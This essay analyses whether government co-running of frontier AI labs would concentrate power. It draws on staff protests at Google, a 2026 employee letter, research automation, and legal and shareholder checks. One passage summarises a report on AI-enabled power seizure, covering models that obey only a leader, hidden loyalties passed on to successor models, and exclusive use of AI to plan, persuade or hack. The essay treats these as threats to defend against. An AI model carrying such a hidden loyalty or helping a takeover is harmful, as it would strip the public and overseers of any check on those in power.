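Some commenters argued that strict regulation is a form of centralisation if one authority decides who may train which model. Davidson and Hadshar use "centralisation" only for a single project that does all the training. Another reader expected the government to take control of the labs without merging them, perhaps by sending someone to politely ask the labs to keep it informed of important decisions.

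That version is closer to what happened in 2026, and it weakens the argument from merger but doesn't defeat it. The table gives the sum of squared power shares for the earlier example with three labs. If the government and all the chief executives always vote together, they form one bloc with 60% of the power, and the three boards and three groups of staff share the rest.

| | Three labs | One merged lab |
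|---|---|---|
| The government decides independently | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| The government and the chief executives always vote together | 0.39 | 0.44 |

An alliance between officials and chief executives can concentrate power more than a merger of labs does. For example, three labs that all take instructions from the White House concentrate power more than one merged lab whose leaders and officials regularly disagree.

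The table understates the effect of a merger, though, because it counts decisions without showing how much a lab can do with them. A merged lab would have everyone's chips, and nobody outside it could build a comparable system.

### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

The limit that people in the industry talk about most is researchers' willingness to leave. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, quotes an expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Losing such people can ruin a lab, so its leaders have to listen to them. But the commentary also notes that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone.

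In 2018, a larger group of employees at Google helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

In 2026 Google's staff failed to stop a deal that let the military use the company's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google had already dropped the pledge about weapons in February 2025. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that about a thousand had eventually signed. Google's management told them it was proud to work with the military.

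Former and current employees gave Nolan several explanations. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and AI was reducing the number of staff companies needed. After Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Some staff didn't know about the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing.

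In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a former research scientist there, writes that he expected the company to ignore the departure of 100 ordinary engineers but perhaps not that of ten people it couldn't replace. He thought the departure of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, might have been enough by itself. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner also sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight.

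Google signed anyway, and Turner resigned. This is one participant's account, and he warns that readers can't check his claims about private conversations, but it fits the outcome. A few irreplaceable people have leverage only if they are willing to leave together, and those with the most influence usually also have the most to lose by leaving.

The government was only a customer in both years, so Google's staff lost much of their influence before any official shared in running the company. But Washington's treatment of Anthropic gave Google's leaders a reason to think that giving in to staff would hurt the company.

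Staff also helped each other across company lines. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint letter in which employees accused the government of playing the companies off against each other and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Classification would make it illegal for staff to share much of this information, and a merger would leave them no colleagues at rival labs to share it with.

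### A letter that the labs' leaders supported

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement did not ask for a pause. The signatories argued that no company or country could slow down alone.

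The open letter from frontier lab employees had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy of the first day's list that akrolsmir posted (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A day later, thezvi counted 1,224 and called it the most important open letter in years (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Nolan reported that the signatories included senior executives (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

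Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so it should not be treated as a revolt. The letter shows that many researchers wanted the government more involved, but not whether they could stop a chief executive who disagreed with them. Almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names even though their leaders approved, so some may have worried about their employers or future clearances.

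The letter also gives a reason to doubt that a government would push staff aside. In it, many staff asked for the government's help because they couldn't slow their own companies down. If officials listened to researchers directly, co-running could give staff influence they were losing inside the companies.

### When models do the research

Staff have leverage only while a lab needs them, as OpenAI needed its employees in 2023. The physicists who signed Leo Szilard's petition in 1945 had no leverage because the Manhattan Project no longer needed them.

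Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models as raters. People also supervised the work that Claude led, so the figure doesn't mean Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers. But if the trend continues, threats to resign will matter less at every lab, with or without a government partner.

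Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered the extreme case in a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Past leaders who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. AI systems that can do these jobs remove that obstacle. The report describes three ways this could become dangerous.

First, a head of state or chief executive could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only him. Second, someone who controls training could give models a hidden loyalty, which they might then pass on to the models they help build. Third, a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade or hack on a scale nobody else could match.

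If AI systems do the staff's work and always follow the chief executive, he effectively has two of the three votes in the earlier example.

| | No government | Independent government veto | Government always sides with the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff decide for themselves | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| AI workforce follows the chief executive | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The sum of squares rises from 0.33 to 1 without any government involvement. An independent government veto then helps much more than before, because it halves the figure instead of reducing it slightly. Automation therefore strengthens the case for an outside check, but makes an alliance between the chief executive and the government more dangerous, since fewer people would be left to resist it.

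Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that labs train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the labs' own executives and governments. They want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties. They also say labs should prevent insiders from secretly altering models, restrict access to versions that obey any instruction, and share advanced capabilities with several independent institutions. They recommend that governments buy AI from more than one supplier and set rules for how officials may use it.

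These measures depend on people who have a reason to enforce them. A president and a chief executive who both wanted an obedient system could remove the refusals and dismiss the auditors. Having several labs and several buyers makes this harder, because all of them would have to take part.

The rule about refusals also conflicts with what the Pentagon wanted in 2026. Nolan quotes a lawyer who read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove safeguards that prevent a lawful use. A coup isn't lawful, but a model without safeguards can't refuse to help with one. Officials can fairly object that people could die if a model refuses legitimate orders in a crisis, and that a private company would have decided when it refuses. A short published list of forbidden uses, which Congress could debate and amend, might satisfy both sides better than a company's private rules or no rules at all.

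Governments could also replace staff's fading leverage with formal rights. Brookings suggests that employees might elect a director or form a council that managers have to consult. In Germany, employees choose half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 staff. An elected director would keep their vote even when the lab no longer needs the employees who elected them, though a company with few human employees might find it easy to influence the election.

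### Lawsuits and state laws

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in open court. It would have had more trouble if the dispute had concerned classified work, because the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. In 1991 the navy cancelled a stealth aircraft that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were developing, and the companies sued, claiming that officials had withheld technical knowledge they needed. The courts couldn't examine that claim without exposing secrets, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides roughly where they were before the lawsuit.

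Co-running could weaken other people's lawsuits against a lab even without secrecy. Since 1988, makers of military equipment have had a defence against claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned officials of dangers it knew about. A lab that trained a military model to an approved plan would probably try the same defence. Its leaders would then have less reason to fear being sued over a bad decision that officials had accepted.

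State ownership would restrict lawsuits further, because people can sue the federal government only when Congress has allowed it. Residents of Utah and neighbouring states who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada sued over cancers in their families. In 1984 a judge found the government liable in ten cases. An appeals court reversed the decision three years later. It ruled that the law protects officials' policy judgements, including the Atomic Energy Commission's choices about monitoring and warnings. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990.

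A federally owned lab might also escape state laws, because the Constitution stops states from regulating the federal government's own operations unless Congress consents. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The lead sponsors of three such laws defended the need for action in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), after AI agents had hacked real companies. The state attorneys general who obtained a safety committee at OpenAI could also do much less at a federal lab.

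Public ownership also adds some legal limits. Anyone can request records from a federal agency, though officials may withhold classified ones. The Constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches restrict the government but not private companies. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak, the passenger railway, had to respect free speech because the government had created it for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its board. A lab with one government director probably wouldn't meet that test, so it could lose some of the limits on private companies without gaining the limits on government.

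### Shareholders and what they can find out

Shareholders can restrain a lab's leaders only if they know what the lab is doing. A listed company must normally tell investors about serious risks, but it must leave classified information out of its public filings. The president can also exempt a company from some bookkeeping rules when it cooperates with a national security agency. George W. Bush delegated that power in 2006 to the director of national intelligence, now Jay Clayton.

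Investors can sometimes use internal records to hold directors responsible. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, shareholders obtained board documents and used them to argue that the directors had no proper system for monitoring safety. They settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. If Boeing's board had discussed the aircraft only in classified meetings, the shareholders would have had little evidence to show the judge.

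Anthropic's shareholders have an additional right because it is a public benefit corporation. In a listed company of this kind, investors who together own 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Secrecy would weaken this apparent check on recklessness in the same way, because investors who suspected that the lab had ignored a dangerous test result would need to see the result.

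A state takeover can suspend shareholders' rights even when they keep their shares. In 2008 a federal agency took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and assumed the powers of their shareholders and directors. Four years later, the government changed the terms of its rescue so that nearly all the profits went to the Treasury. Shareholders sued for years, and in 2023 a jury awarded them about $612 million for breach of contract, but they got no say in running the companies.

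Losing investors' influence would have a less certain effect on safety than losing staff's influence. Investors often press a lab to release products sooner, and in 2023 they wanted OpenAI's board to take Altman back. A lab with fewer impatient shareholders might be more careful. But its leaders would also have one fewer group to satisfy, so safety could improve while power became more concentrated.

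### What co-running would do by itself

The table lists the effects of shared decisions separately from the effects of other changes that might accompany them. It covers the case where the government holds a veto but owns at most a small stake.

| Limit on leaders | Shared decisions alone | Secrecy | Merger | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly unchanged; officials may listen to them | Harder to organise or warn the public | No rival employer | The lab needs them less |
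| Outside directors | Stronger if officials inform them, weaker if officials deal only with the chief executive | The lab may exclude them | One board replaces several | Fewer people inside to learn from |
| Investors | Mostly unchanged | They can't see the main risks | Their shares may lose votes or disappear | They may gain if the lab needs more chips |
| Rival labs | Unchanged | They know less about each other | Gone | The leading lab may pull further ahead |
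| Courts and state law | Some claims become harder | Evidence becomes unavailable | Weaker if the project is federal | Mostly unchanged |

Shared decisions alone would remove very few of the other limits on a lab's leaders, so the argument that co-running would narrow the circle of power depends mostly on secrecy and merger. Some secrecy is probable, because officials would get involved largely for security reasons. A merger is much less likely, since in 2026 the administration negotiated with several competing labs and showed no sign of wanting to combine them.

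Automation doesn't depend on the government, but how far it has progressed when a government joins a lab affects whom officials have to bargain with. If researchers are still essential, the government has to consider what they will accept, and might write protections for them into the agreement. If models already do most of the research, it may need to bargain only with the chief executive.
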